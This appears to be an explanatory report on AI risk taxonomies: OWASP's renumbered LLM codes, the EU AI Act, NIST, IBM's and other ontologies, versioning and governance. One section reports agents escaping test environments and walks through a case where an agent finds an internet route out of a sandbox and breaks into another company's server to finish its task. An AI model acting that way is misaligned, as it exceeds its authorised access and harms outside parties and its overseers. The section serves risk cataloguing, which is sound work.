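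AIRO focuses on AI systems and leaves out the EU AI Act's different risk-management process for general-purpose models, so it largely doesn't cover systemic risk. Its developers acknowledge that relying on a particular interpretation of the Act and the standards may limit its use. AIRO is a good common vocabulary for describing harm, but it can't resolve differences in how the frameworks rate a system's risk.

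### Dhiman's comparison of three frameworks

Dhiman tackles that disagreement directly. The paper, published in August 2026, compares the Act and the NIST framework with ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. It argues that the usual crosswalks between them are incomplete and sometimes misleading, because they match controls and ignore differences in what the frameworks are:

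| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary standard with certification | Voluntary guidance without certification | Binding law |
| What it governs | An organisation's management system | The process of managing risk over a system's life | An AI system, and the companies that supply or use it |
| How it assigns risk | Assessment of risks to the organisation and of the system's impact | Repeated measurement in context | Mainly by a list of uses |
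| What a company can show | Certificate and audit trail | Its own records | Technical documentation and conformity assessment |
| Enforcement | Auditors, customers and contracts | None directly | Fines of up to 7% of global turnover |

Dhiman's alternative, the Unified AI Governance Taxonomy, has five layers for comparing the frameworks. The paper follows one principle, protecting people from discrimination, down through them:

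| Layer | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative purpose | What the framework is trying to protect | Protection from discrimination |
| Governance subject | Who or what it governs | The organisation's fairness policy |
| Risk logic | How it decides what is risky | A method for measuring bias |
| Control architecture | What it requires | The Act's rules on data in Article 10 |
| Evidence and assurance | What proves that the work was done | A documented bias evaluation |

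Read downwards, the layers guide the design of a system. An auditor can read them upwards, from a document to the principle it serves.

The controls themselves go into eight domains:

- accountability and organisational governance
- risk and impact assessment
- data governance and quality
- transparency, documentation and records
- human oversight and autonomy
- robustness, accuracy and security
- monitoring throughout a system's life, including after release
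- suppliers, other third parties and general-purpose AI

Each control links to the ISO clause, NIST subcategory and article of the Act that it serves, and to the evidence. Dhiman expects the domains to stay the same when deadlines and annexes change.

### Why it keeps three verdicts

The taxonomy records a system's legal category, its measured risk and the organisation's own assessment separately. A high legal category and a low measurement don't average out to "medium", because the company still has every duty that the Act attaches to high-risk systems. Dhiman mainly worries that a company will let a favourable internal measurement override a legal duty without anyone noticing. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a use that isn't on the Act's list may prove dangerous when measured.

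One of the paper's two worked cases is a system that sorts medical scans by urgency for a radiologist. It is high-risk under the Act because it is a medical device, and it stays high-risk even if a NIST-style assessment finds little remaining risk. The hospital's clinical validation, robustness tests and security work form one set of evidence, which Dhiman links to Article 15 of the Act, NIST's characteristics of safe and secure systems, and the relevant ISO controls. Reusing tests this way makes sense because their results don't depend on which framework they are used for.

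Other parts of the case are less convincing. A single document is supposed to serve as the Act's risk-management output, NIST's measurements and ISO's impact assessment. Because the three define risk differently, that document would need three sets of conclusions, and possibly three lists of what counts as a loss. The paper also treats Article 14's human oversight requirement as met once the hospital documents that the radiologist makes the decisions. But people who can overrule a system may simply trust it, as the police did with VioGén, so the documentation proves little about whether the radiologist actually oversees the system.

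### Where unification fails

Dhiman acknowledges that the taxonomy can't make an ISO certificate or alignment with NIST count as conformity with the Act, and that it can't remove the conflict between classifying risk by a legal list and measuring it in context. Dhiman also notes that enforcement is uneven between the three frameworks and between EU member states, and that all three only partly cover general-purpose models and agents.

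The model is also conceptual and untested in the field. The two cases only illustrate how it should work. Dhiman proposes a good test, which is to apply the model to a portfolio of real systems and compare the duplicated work and the gaps found with those of separate compliance programmes.

The paper's sourcing is another reason for caution. Several claims about how the frameworks fit together rest on vendors' guides, and some references don't match the claims they are cited for. For example, the paper cites a 2010 chapter for the details of ISO/IEC 42001's annexes, but the standard came out in 2023. The comparison's broad distinctions are sound, but a curator should check individual mappings against the original documents.

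### Why a mapped control doesn't prove compliance

Under the Act, a company gets a *presumption of conformity* if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. Following a crosswalk does not create this presumption.

So far the Act has one harmonised standard, EN 18286. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026) reports that it was published in October and that the others are still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert says it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The Commission hadn't requested a standard for general-purpose models by then. It recommends a code of practice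 instead, which doesn't give the same presumption of conformity.

ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a substitute. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office said in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 wasn't fully aligned with the final AI Act. In a presentation, the British standards body BSI (2026) lists what Article 17 of the Act requires of a quality management system and finds nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting serious incidents or communicating with the authorities. BSI has an interest in promoting new standards, but these gaps are specific enough for a reader to check.

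A mapping can look reasonable and still mislead. Dhiman puts the Act's rules on incident reporting in the same row as ISO's clauses on performance evaluation and improvement. A company that reports incidents as the Act requires may well satisfy those clauses, but a company that satisfies the clauses may have no procedure for telling a regulator that its chatbot injured someone. Compliance with the Act's rules is therefore evidence of compliance with ISO's clauses, but not the reverse, and the table doesn't record this difference.

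Companies have more time to close such gaps than the original Act allowed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act partly because the standards were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
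| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's rules, apart from those with their own dates |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the two dates for high-risk systems. The scan-sorting system shows why a database can't store just one date per system. Dhiman assigns it the 2028 date because it is a medical device, but adds that its triage function also raises questions under Annex III, where the date is eight months earlier. A lawyer has to decide which date applies, because a mapping between frameworks can't determine it.

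A merged ontology can still help with the legal work if its relations don't imply compliance. NIST's supportive style of mapping suits this better than set relations or SKOS matches, because it can record that an ISO control *supports* an article of the Act without implying that the control is enough to satisfy it. The chatbot company could then find every document relevant to Article 9 in one search and keep its conclusion about compliance in a separate record, along with who reached it and which version of the law they used.

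## Keeping the ontology current

In 2025, the chatbot company could correctly file Test-12, its test for made-up facts, under OWASP's code LLM09, which then meant Misinformation. Since August 2026, LLM09 has meant Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which concerns the databases from which a chatbot retrieves documents. If a hospital searched for LLM09 today to find out whether one patient's records could leak into another patient's answers, it would get the test for made-up facts instead. The software would report no error because the code still exists.

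LLM09 had already changed its meaning once. It stood for Overreliance in version 1.1 of the list, and OWASP's page on that risk gives the code without a year.

### What OWASP's renumbering breaks

The table shows what happens to a mapping that somebody stored in 2025 under the code alone:

| Code | Meaning in 2025 | Meaning in 2026 | A mapping stored in 2025 now points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | The right risk, with a wider scope |
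| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The right risk |
| LLM03 | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency | The wrong risk |
| LLM04 | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain | The wrong risk |
| LLM05 | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning | The wrong risk |
| LLM06 | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption | The wrong risk |
| LLM07 | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation | The wrong risk |
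| LLM08 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure | The wrong risk |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The wrong risk |
| LLM10 | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling | The wrong risk |

The change from version 1.1 to 2025 was about as bad. Only LLM01 kept its meaning, and Excessive Agency has now had a different number in each of three editions (LLM08, LLM06 and LLM03).

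The OWASP codes change because they are ranks. A ranking should change when the evidence does, so a rank is a poor identifier for a risk. Invicti reports that OWASP based the 2026 ranking 75% on a vote of practitioners and 25% on a collection of 7,714 incidents. Even LLM01 is less stable than it looks, because prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had used only the incident data.

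How much damage this does depends on what people stored. Four forms are in use or easy to imagine:

| Stored form | Example | After the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Code alone | LLM09 | Points to another risk without warning in eight cases out of ten |
| Code and name | llm09_misinformation | Finds no match in eight cases out of ten, so somebody notices |
| Name alone | Misinformation | Finds a match in nine cases out of ten, but hides any change in the definition |
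| Code and edition | LLM09:2025 | Keeps its meaning |

Snyk's *Overreliance on LLMs*, a training page, gives the code without a year. Akka's *Hazard reference* has the year 2025 in a heading, but the keys Akka's software stores contain only a number and a name, such as "llm01_prompt_injection". Escape's *Security Test*, the documentation for a scanning tool, labels overreliance "LLM09:2023", which distinguishes it from both later risks.

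OWASP's own incident reports have the same break. According to Claw Times, the round-up for the first quarter of 2026 sorted its eight incidents by the 2025 list, while OWASP's third-quarter round-up uses the 2026 list. Anyone who charted "LLM06" across the year would count excessive agency in the first quarter and runaway computing costs in the third.

### Rules that prevent this

The most important rule is to put the edition in the identifier. OWASP has done this since 2025, with codes such as "LLM07:2025". Including the edition only helps if people copy the whole code.

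A publisher should also never give an old identifier to a new concept. In 2025, OWASP added Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* calls an "entirely new section," and gave it Excessive Agency's old number. An arbitrary code would have avoided this. A curator can work around the problem by creating stable identifiers inside the ontology and storing OWASP's code as an attribute.

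Old entries need to stay in the database, marked as retired and with a pointer to whatever replaced them. NIST does this for whole documents. Its page for Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, has a note that the 2023 draft of a differently numbered report makes this one obsolete. That leads a reader to the right document but not to the right attack within it, so an ontology needs a pointer for each entry:

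```
identifier      owasp-llm-2025:system-prompt-leakage
status          retired
retired on      2026-08-03
replaced by     owasp-llm-2026:hidden-context-exposure
relation        broadMatch
reason          New entry covers all hidden context, not just the prompt
```

The relation matters because a new entry is often not equivalent to the one it replaces. Without the relation, software would probably move every old mapping to the new entry unchanged.

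Every mapping also needs a date and the editions of both catalogues, for which SSSOM has fields.

Finally, somebody has to review a mapping when either side changes. OWASP's 2026 list makes this easier. Invicti reports that the list replaces the links scattered through the 2025 entries with one appendix, which maps all ten risks to stated versions of nine outside frameworks. A new framework release doesn't change what these mappings refer to, but it can make them out of date. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists updates in 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, or about one every three months. At that rate, the OWASP appendix will be several ATLAS releases behind within a year.

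ATLAS numbers its data separately from its website, so a curator can track data releases and ignore website redesigns. In DPV, which is also a good model, Esteves and colleagues put the release number in the risk extension's web address and link to the previous release and a list of changes. Golpayegani's AIRO file is less carefully versioned. Its metadata give an issue date of January 2023 and a modification date of May 2024, but the version is just "1.0", so two people could both cite AIRO 1.0 and have different files.

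### Editions in AI Atlas Nexus

AI Atlas Nexus partly follows these rules. In IBM's sample mapping file, the prefix for OWASP's list is "owasp-llm-2.0". That presumably means the 2025 list, since the previous one was version 1.1. But the prefix is short for the web address of the OWASP project's home page, which doesn't include an edition, so "2.0" disappears when a program writes out the identifier in full. The full identifier is unambiguous only if its second half, which names the risk, also includes the edition.

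IBM's package page for version 1.2.2 names the OWASP list but not its edition. That version dates from May 2026 or earlier, so it can't contain the list that OWASP published in August. It is unclear whether IBM has added the new list since. If IBM adds it, the 2026 entries should be a separate taxonomy next to the old one. Overwriting the ten old names would leave the existing mappings in place but make most of them wrong.

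IBM has also changed the address of its own ontology, which in 2025 contained the project's old name, "risk-atlas-nexus", and now contains "ai-atlas-nexus". Any outside database that used the old address as an identifier has to be updated or rely on a redirect. Golpayegani and colleagues avoided this problem for AIRO and VAIR by registering permanent addresses with an independent service, which can forward readers to the new location if the files move.

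IBM handled another change better. The relation between a risk and its taxonomy used to be "isDefinedBy" and is now "isDefinedByTaxonomy".

 

The old and new versions share an underlying identifier, a general relation meaning "is part of", so queries that use this identifier work with either. But a contributor's file that still has the old field name needs an edit.

### A new label: from AI to SI

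A new edition can change a category's name, its scope, or the set of risks in the catalogue. A new name is the easiest change to handle. The curator keeps the identifier and mappings and records the old name as a synonym so that people can still find the entry.

NIST's draft on adversarial machine learning, released in November 2026, is mostly a change of terminology from "AI" to "SI". NIST (2025) described "current challenges in the life cycle of AI systems", and NIST's bulletin announcing the draft uses the same phrase with "SI systems". National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning* lists the 2025 edition's intended readers as people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems, and the bulletin gives the same list with "SI" in place of "AI". Both editions arrange attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life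 cycle, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

The bulletin sets no capability threshold for "super intelligence" (SI), so it is better to read the phrase as a synonym for the earlier term. A curator who took it literally would conclude that the draft no longer covers a spam filter, and would delete mappings that are probably still sound.

The document's number has also changed from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102, so a program that watches for new editions under the old number will miss this one. The draft's narrower focus on agentic systems could change what an attack category covers even if its name stays the same. Curators should therefore compare the two indexes entry by entry before moving any mappings, and keep the 2025 edition as the main target until NIST finishes the new one.

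### A wider scope: from system prompts to hidden context

A system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot, which users don't normally see. OWASP's 2025 entry, System Prompt Leakage, covered the risk that these instructions contain something sensitive. In one of its examples, a bank chatbot's prompt includes the daily transaction limit, which helps an attacker look for ways around it.

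The 2026 entry, Hidden Context Exposure, is much broader than the old category. According to SecureFlag, a security training company, it covers developer instructions, retrieved policy documents, and descriptions of the tools the model can call, as well as the system prompt. The old category therefore has a broadMatch to the new one.

That relation determines which of the old mappings a curator can keep. A category in another catalogue that equals or falls within System Prompt Leakage also falls within Hidden Context Exposure, so software can update those mappings automatically, changing any exactMatch to a broadMatch. A person has to check any other relation, including records that two categories are unrelated, which are easy to overlook because they seem finished. For example, a category about leaked tool descriptions was unrelated to System Prompt Leakage but belongs under Hidden Context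 Exposure.

Here too, old evidence can seem to cover more than it does, as it did when Eticas widened its category for data leaks. For example, a test that tries to make the chatbot repeat its system prompt does not check whether it reveals its tool descriptions.

The new name at least gives people a reason to check the entry, but other 2026 entries changed and kept their old names. According to Invicti, prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images or sound and instructions that persist in a model's memory. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth place to tenth, although its scope grew. Only Vector and Embedding Weaknesses has an explicit note that its scope is unchanged. Comparing only the names would therefore miss most of the important changes.

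### A new risk: agents

The IBM Atlas had four categories of risk in March 2025. By 2026, Golpayegani and colleagues list a fifth, for agentic risks.

Adding a category doesn't break existing mappings, but it can make two kinds of record out of date. If a curator recorded in early 2025 that the Atlas had no counterpart to some risk from agents, that record may now be wrong. A mapping to an older IBM category may also be out of date if the new category fits the risk better. For example, a curator might have filed an agent's misuse of a tool under a general heading because nothing more specific existed, and that mapping would still look valid.

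Somebody first has to notice that a new category is needed. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, tried to do this systematically for AI agents at work. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to list up to five things that could go wrong when an agent helped with or took over each of 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. This produced 8,356 scenarios. Forty-five workers rated 450 of them, all from their own occupations, at an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility.

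The researchers then added 222 real incidents and 11 failures from a study of agents' behaviour, and tried to fit everything into an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks by Li and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini sorted the generated scenarios, and people sorted the real cases. The researchers looked for common themes among the items that didn't fit, and made each theme a subcategory if it belonged under an existing category, or a new category if it didn't.

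The resulting taxonomy has 15 categories, three more than Li and colleagues' taxonomy, but 44 subcategories instead of 48. At least four of the old subcategories must have been merged, moved or dropped. Anyone who has filed material under the older taxonomy would need a record of what happened to each one.

The most useful result for curators is that none of the 8,356 generated scenarios fell under "Geopolitical and Security Risks", a category that exists only because of the real incidents. A language model can produce thousands of plausible risks and still miss a whole class of them, perhaps here because the prompt asked about ordinary tasks, so curators also need incident reports.

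The case for the new categories is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Twenty-six workers classified 130 scenarios with three taxonomies. They succeeded 97.7% of the time with the new one and 96.2% with Li and colleagues' version, a difference of about two scenarios. They rated the new taxonomy slightly easier to use, at 5.75 against 5.46 on a seven-point scale.

The third taxonomy tested was the MIT repository's, in an edition with 23 subdomains (it now has 24). Workers succeeded with it 96.9% of the time, but 52% of their choices fell in a single domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". A category this broad can hide a new risk, because workers can place the risk there instead of marking it as unmatched. Curators should watch for categories that fill up quickly as well as items that fit nowhere.

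### AIRO through seven versions of the AI Act

Golpayegani and colleagues had to update AIRO while the EU AI Act was still being written. They worked from seven texts: the Commission's proposal of April 2021, two texts from the Council, Parliament's position, a provisional agreement, a corrected version and the final Act of July 2024. They describe the changes to AIRO's classes and relations as "minimal".

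One reason is that little of the core comes from the Act. Only five of AIRO's 56 classes take their definitions from its Article 3, while eight use ISO's risk vocabulary. The standards also changed, but mostly without affecting the ontology. When ISO replaced its 2009 risk vocabulary in 2022, the researchers had to update their citations but not the design. They did have to revise their AI concepts that year because of a standard on AI terminology. A 2023 standard on AI risk management required no changes because it reused existing definitions.

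The ontology's structure has stayed stable, but most of the changes affected the definitions of the five classes taken from Article 3. One of these classes is "AI system", on which the rest of the ontology depends. If its definition changes, the ontology covers a different set of products even though the diagram stays the same. The claim of stability is also hard to check, because the researchers released only one version and left the earlier ones in the project's editing history.

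The detailed lists in VAIR changed more. When lawmakers revised the Act's list of high-risk uses, some of VAIR's purposes no longer had a basis in that list. The researchers kept these purposes to make the vocabulary more complete. Old records that use them also still work, but each purpose needs a status and a date, or a program could treat a use as high-risk after lawmakers had removed it from the list. The problem will recur, because the Act lets the Commission amend the list.

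### Where to file an agent that escapes

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December. Incidents like these are a good test for a merged ontology because most catalogues assume the attacker is a person.

In a simplified case, a developer gives an agent a security exercise in a closed test environment. The agent finds an overlooked route to the internet and breaks into another company's server because that helps it finish the exercise, although nobody told it to do so or tampered with it.

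| Catalogue | Nearest place | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP list for agents | Rogue agents | Well, to judge by the name |
| OWASP list for LLM applications, 2026 | Excessive Agency | Well if the agent had more access than it needed, less well if it broke through a sound barrier |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Information Security | Partly, since the category includes attacks that AI makes easier |
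| NIST attack taxonomy, 2025 edition and 2026 draft | None | Both cover attacks on AI systems, not attacks by them |
| MITRE ATLAS | None | Its techniques are for attacking AI systems, though ATT&CK could describe the break-in |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Agentic risks | Well, but the March 2025 edition had no such category |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Correct but very broad |
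| Workplace taxonomy by La Malfa and colleagues | Geopolitical and Security Risks, or Erroneous Actions | A curator could defend either |
| AILuminate | None | It scores what a chatbot writes, and this is something an agent does |

OWASP's entry on rogue agents is in its list for agents, which Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* distinguishes from the list for LLM applications. Whether Excessive Agency applies depends on the cause, since an agent that exploits an unknown flaw in its container may not have been granted excessive permissions.

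MIT's causal labels are also difficult to apply here. The entity is clearly the AI, and the timing is before deployment, although the victim is outside the laboratory. The intent is harder to label because the agent broke in on purpose, as a step towards its goal, but the developer did not intend the break-in.

The catalogues are easier to connect if the curator divides the event into parts, as in the triage example:

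```
Test environment            has vulnerability     Overlooked internet route
Agent pursuing its task     is risk source for    Attack on outside system
Attack on outside system    has consequence       Break-in at a company
Break-in at a company       has impact            Customers' data exposed
```

Excessive Agency now applies to the agent's access, rogue agents to the attack, and ATT&CK techniques to the break-in. If an injected instruction had set the agent off, NIST's attack taxonomy would apply at the start of the chain. The company that owned the server can use the same record and enter the agent as a threat to its own system.

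The ontology should still have its own entry for an agent that attacks systems outside its authorised environment. Otherwise a regulator looking for every such case would have to sift through several broad categories. The curator can link the new entry to OWASP's rogue agents category and record that NIST's 2025 edition and 2026 draft have no counterpart. That record may become outdated, because NIST is still taking comments on the draft and attacks by agents are an obvious addition to request.

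## Who maintains the ontology and who decides

Somebody has to approve and name a new entry for agents that attack outside systems, and take responsibility for its mappings. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a summit on AI data infrastructure, points out that companies must decide who is accountable for an ontology's correctness, but rarely have the governance structures of a standards body. Five existing projects would each handle a proposal for this entry differently.

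### Five ways to approve a change

AI Atlas Nexus is open source, but IBM runs it. To add an entry, a contributor copies the project's files, makes the change and asks IBM to merge it. IBM describes its approach to curation as "community-driven", but its instructions for contributors list no reviewer for new mappings and no way to appeal a refusal. In practice, IBM makes the final decision. A rejected contributor can still copy the whole project under its Apache 2.0 licence and run a separate version, called a fork, but this adds another vocabulary to the field.

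The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) belongs to a W3C community group. Anyone can join for free after signing W3C's contributor agreement, and the group accepts new concepts by consensus. Its chairs choose how the group reaches decisions. Despite the W3C name, a community group's publications are not W3C standards.

The OWASP GenAI project, which publishes the LLM list, sets out its rules in *Project Governance*. Any community member may propose a change, and it passes if nobody objects during a period of at least 72 hours ("lazy consensus"). A dispute goes to the leader of the relevant initiative, then to the core management team, then to the board. Everyone may speak before a vote, but only initiative leaders, the core team and the board have binding votes. The board and the core team also elect new board members, and the board can rewrite the rules on its own at any time.

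Lazy consensus suits small corrections but is riskier for mappings. A curator has to know both catalogues to spot a bad mapping, so three days without an objection may only mean that nobody with that knowledge looked.

NIST's Online Informative References programme collects mappings between documents, so it has no process for adding a risk category. Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024) explain in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* that outsiders can submit a mapping if they wrote one of the documents or know it well. NIST checks that the submission follows its specification and authenticates who sent it. One of the documents in every mapping must be a NIST publication, so the programme could accept a mapping from OWASP's list to a NIST document but not one from OWASP's list to the IBM Atlas.

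Submitters can also rate how strong each relationship is, but NIST prescribes no method for this. Two submitters' ratings are therefore hard to compare.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry consortium hosted by the standards body OASIS. In October 2025, Google announced that it was donating the risk data from its Secure AI Framework to CoSAI's Risk Map. The donation moved the data from Google to a group that includes its competitors, although the categories were originally Google's. Under the contribution rules of one CoSAI repository, people should propose content through forms on GitHub, while routine changes such as software updates can go straight into the main version.

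| Project | Who may propose | Who approves | How disputes end | Who pays | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Atlas Nexus | Anyone | IBM | IBM decides, or the contributor starts a fork | IBM | Apache 2.0 |
| Data Privacy Vocabulary | Members of the group, which anyone can join | The group, by consensus | Discussion led by the chairs | Members' employers and research grants | W3C's licence |
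| OWASP GenAI project | Any community member | The community by lazy consensus, or its leaders by vote | Initiative leader, core team, then board | Sponsors, the OWASP Foundation and volunteers | CC BY-SA 4.0 for documents and data |
| NIST's reference programme | A document's author or an expert on it | NIST, against its specification | NIST decides what to list | US government, with submitters doing the mapping | NIST's own text has no US copyright |
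| CoSAI Risk Map | Anyone, through GitHub | The project's maintainers | Governing board, which includes sponsors | Member companies | Open licence, as OASIS requires |

A company that needs an entry next week will probably find it easiest to use Nexus or its own fork. In NIST's programme, every mapping has an authenticated source, which is useful when a customer or auditor will rely on the mapping. Any of the others could copy this feature.

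### How AIRO and VAIR joined the Data Privacy Vocabulary

The integration of AIRO and VAIR into DPV is the closest thing the field has to a completed merger. Golpayegani and colleagues describe how it happened. DPV's group started in 2019 with a vocabulary for processing personal data, based mainly on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. AIRO's developers noticed that the two projects shared concepts such as data, and AIRO already used six classes from DPV.

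The developers first asked the group to discuss its scope. After deliberating, the group agreed to cover AI as a form of technology and to divide DPV into modules, so that material on AI or on a particular law could sit in its own extension. Only then did the developers propose concepts from AIRO and VAIR. The accepted concepts went into four places:

- a new extension for the EU AI Act
- a new extension for AI
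- the existing technology extension
- the existing risk extension

The DPV group had worked on narrowly defined lists, such as categories of personal data, and had never incorporated a large vocabulary from outside. It also had to add concepts for a second law without breaking the ones people already used for the GDPR.

Golpayegani and colleagues don't list the concepts that the group changed or rejected, and they report no objections or votes. The published vocabularies differ, for instance in where they put misuse. But the group may have had its own model of misuse before it received AIRO, so the differences don't show what it changed. The rejected concepts and the reasons for rejecting them would be the most useful part of the record for anyone planning another merger.

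The researchers count the group's acceptance as a further check on their ontologies' quality. Acceptance is some evidence of quality, since members had to agree that each concept was relevant to DPV as a whole. But the check was not fully independent, because Pandit, who helped develop AIRO, has also chaired the DPV group, and Golpayegani worked on DPV's risk extension.

The main benefit of the merger is continuity. AIRO and VAIR came out of temporary research grants, while the DPV group maintains its work regularly and has users who depend on it. So far, few people have used the merged version. Among works citing the original papers, the researchers counted 22 that reused AIRO and eight that reused VAIR, but only two that reused AIRO through DPV, one of them the Eticas taxonomy. The researchers still offer AIRO and VAIR separately because small vocabularies are easier to reuse. That is reasonable,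 but somebody now has to keep two versions of the same concepts consistent.

### How OWASP weighed votes against incidents

OWASP's ranking determines which risks are listed, as well as their order. A risk ranked eleventh gets no code or entry, so other catalogues have nothing to map to. Until 2026, practitioners chose which risks to include using only their judgement.

The 7,714 incident records behind the 2026 edition came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company that interviewed the list's founder, Steve Wilson. The project built classifiers to process the records, 6,639 of which (86%) had enough detail to sort.

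The project's leaders said they based three quarters of the ranking on the vote and only one quarter on incidents because the list is meant to express a consensus, and because one unusual year of incidents shouldn't override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. Incidents still count enough to move an entry when they would rank it very differently from the vote.

The effect of the weights is easy to see with invented scores from 0 to 10:

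| Risk | Vote | Incidents | 75% vote, 25% incidents | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared, but with hardly any recorded incidents | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Average on both | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Little feared, but with many recorded incidents | 2 | 9 | 3.75 | 5.5 |

With OWASP's weights, the most feared risk stays well ahead without a single incident. With equal weights, the least feared risk comes first.

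On the real list, prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, which Invicti calls the widest gap in the list, but it rose only from ninth place to seventh. Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency ranked broadly the same in both.

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes its report as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the same argument could protect any popular category from contrary evidence, because many incidents would be read as a sign of serious risk and few as a sign of working defences. A better test would compare systems with and without defences, or count attempted attacks as well as successful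 ones.

The incident record is also biased, because it includes only what people report. Anyone who checks a chatbot's false answer can see the error, and it may end up in the news. A company that stops a prompt injection has little reason to report it to a public database. The vote and the incident record therefore measure different things, and a merged ontology should store both results next to each category instead of only the combined rank. The hospital could then see that misinformation ranks differently in the practitioners' vote and the incident record.

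### What biomedicine has that AI risk lacks

Biologists have maintained shared ontologies for more than 25 years. Many of these ontologies belong to the OBO Foundry, a volunteer-run collaboration whose members agree to common principles. An ontology must have an open licence, a standard file format, stable identifiers, dated versions and written definitions. It also needs a stated scope, several independent users, and a named person responsible for it. The Foundry automatically checks ontologies against many of these principles and publishes the results for each one.

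AI risk catalogues would fail some of these principles for reasons that software can't fix. The Foundry wants each ontology to cover its own subject and reuse other ontologies' terms for everything else. If risk publishers followed that rule, OWASP might be responsible for prompt injection, and NIST and IBM would have to use its entry and definition. No publisher has offered to give up a category in this way. The Foundry also accepts only licences that require nothing more than credit. AIRO would pass, but OWASP's default licence has a further condition.

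The Gene Ontology, the best known member, describes what genes do. It began in 1998, when the groups running the databases for fruit flies, mice and yeast agreed to use the same terms, and it now has roughly 40,000 of them. Professional curators at the participating databases read research papers and record which gene does what, with a code for the kind of evidence. If they need a term that doesn't exist, they request it on a public tracker, and the ontology's editors decide whether to add it. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has funded the work for more than two decades.

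The curators who request terms under this arrangement also use them every working day, so they soon notice if a definition is unclear. That may matter more than the money. AI risk has no comparable profession. The people who write the catalogues mostly don't file tests or incidents under them, and the people who do, such as the chatbot company's compliance staff, have no regular way to report that two categories are hard to tell apart.

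Biologists can also settle many disagreements, such as what a gene does, by experiment. No experiment can show whether "Hallucination" should include hedged errors, because that is a choice about how to use a word. A risk ontology needs a way to make these choices, such as a vote or a named editor, and a record of the reasons.

The biomedical model is less secure than it looks. In 2025, the US government ended a Harvard grant that paid for much of FlyBase, the fruit fly database that helped found the Gene Ontology. Long-term funding and good rules produced reliable ontologies and better mappings, but medicine still has dozens of disease vocabularies.

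### Vendors with a stake in the categories

A security company benefits if a well-known list includes the problem that its product addresses. The OWASP GenAI project depends partly on sponsorship from such companies. OWASP (2024) named its first 11 sponsors, nearly all of them security firms, and OWASP currently lists sponsorship at $7,500 to $35,000 a year. According to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*, sponsors get joint webinars, other publicity and their logo on every document the project produces.

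OWASP (2026) lists five former sponsors that larger security companies have bought, and presents the acquisitions as a sign of its frameworks' role "in shaping the AI security market". One of the buyers, F5, became a Gold sponsor in September.

Some of the people involved also work for vendors. Wilson sits on the project's board and is an executive at the security company Exabeam. When excessive agency rose to third place, OWASP's announcement quoted a founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, saying that the result "tells enterprises where to start".

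OWASP replies that sponsorship "does not impact project governance, which remains open and unbiased". Some real safeguards support this claim. The project publishes its major decisions, anyone can take part in the discussion, and the incident data, which sponsors don't control, now provide a check on the vote. OWASP's *Antitrust Policy for Board of Directors* requires the parent foundation's board members to disclose conflicts of interest and not vote on the matters involved. But the GenAI project's own governance rules don't require this of the people who vote on its categories.

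Sponsorship is less clearly separated from decision-making at the OWASP AI Exchange, a different project. OWASP lists taking part in developing "global AI security guidelines, standards, and regulations" among the benefits of sponsoring it. People can also contribute without paying, so sponsors aren't buying exclusive access, but advertising participation as a sponsor benefit suggests that paying may make a difference.

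There is no evidence here that a sponsor has paid to have a category included or has blocked one, and excluding vendors would remove many of the people who know the attacks best. The project could ask voters who employs them and publish the ranking with and without the votes of security vendors' employees, which would help more than general assurances. If the two rankings were nearly the same, the worry about vendor influence would mostly go away.

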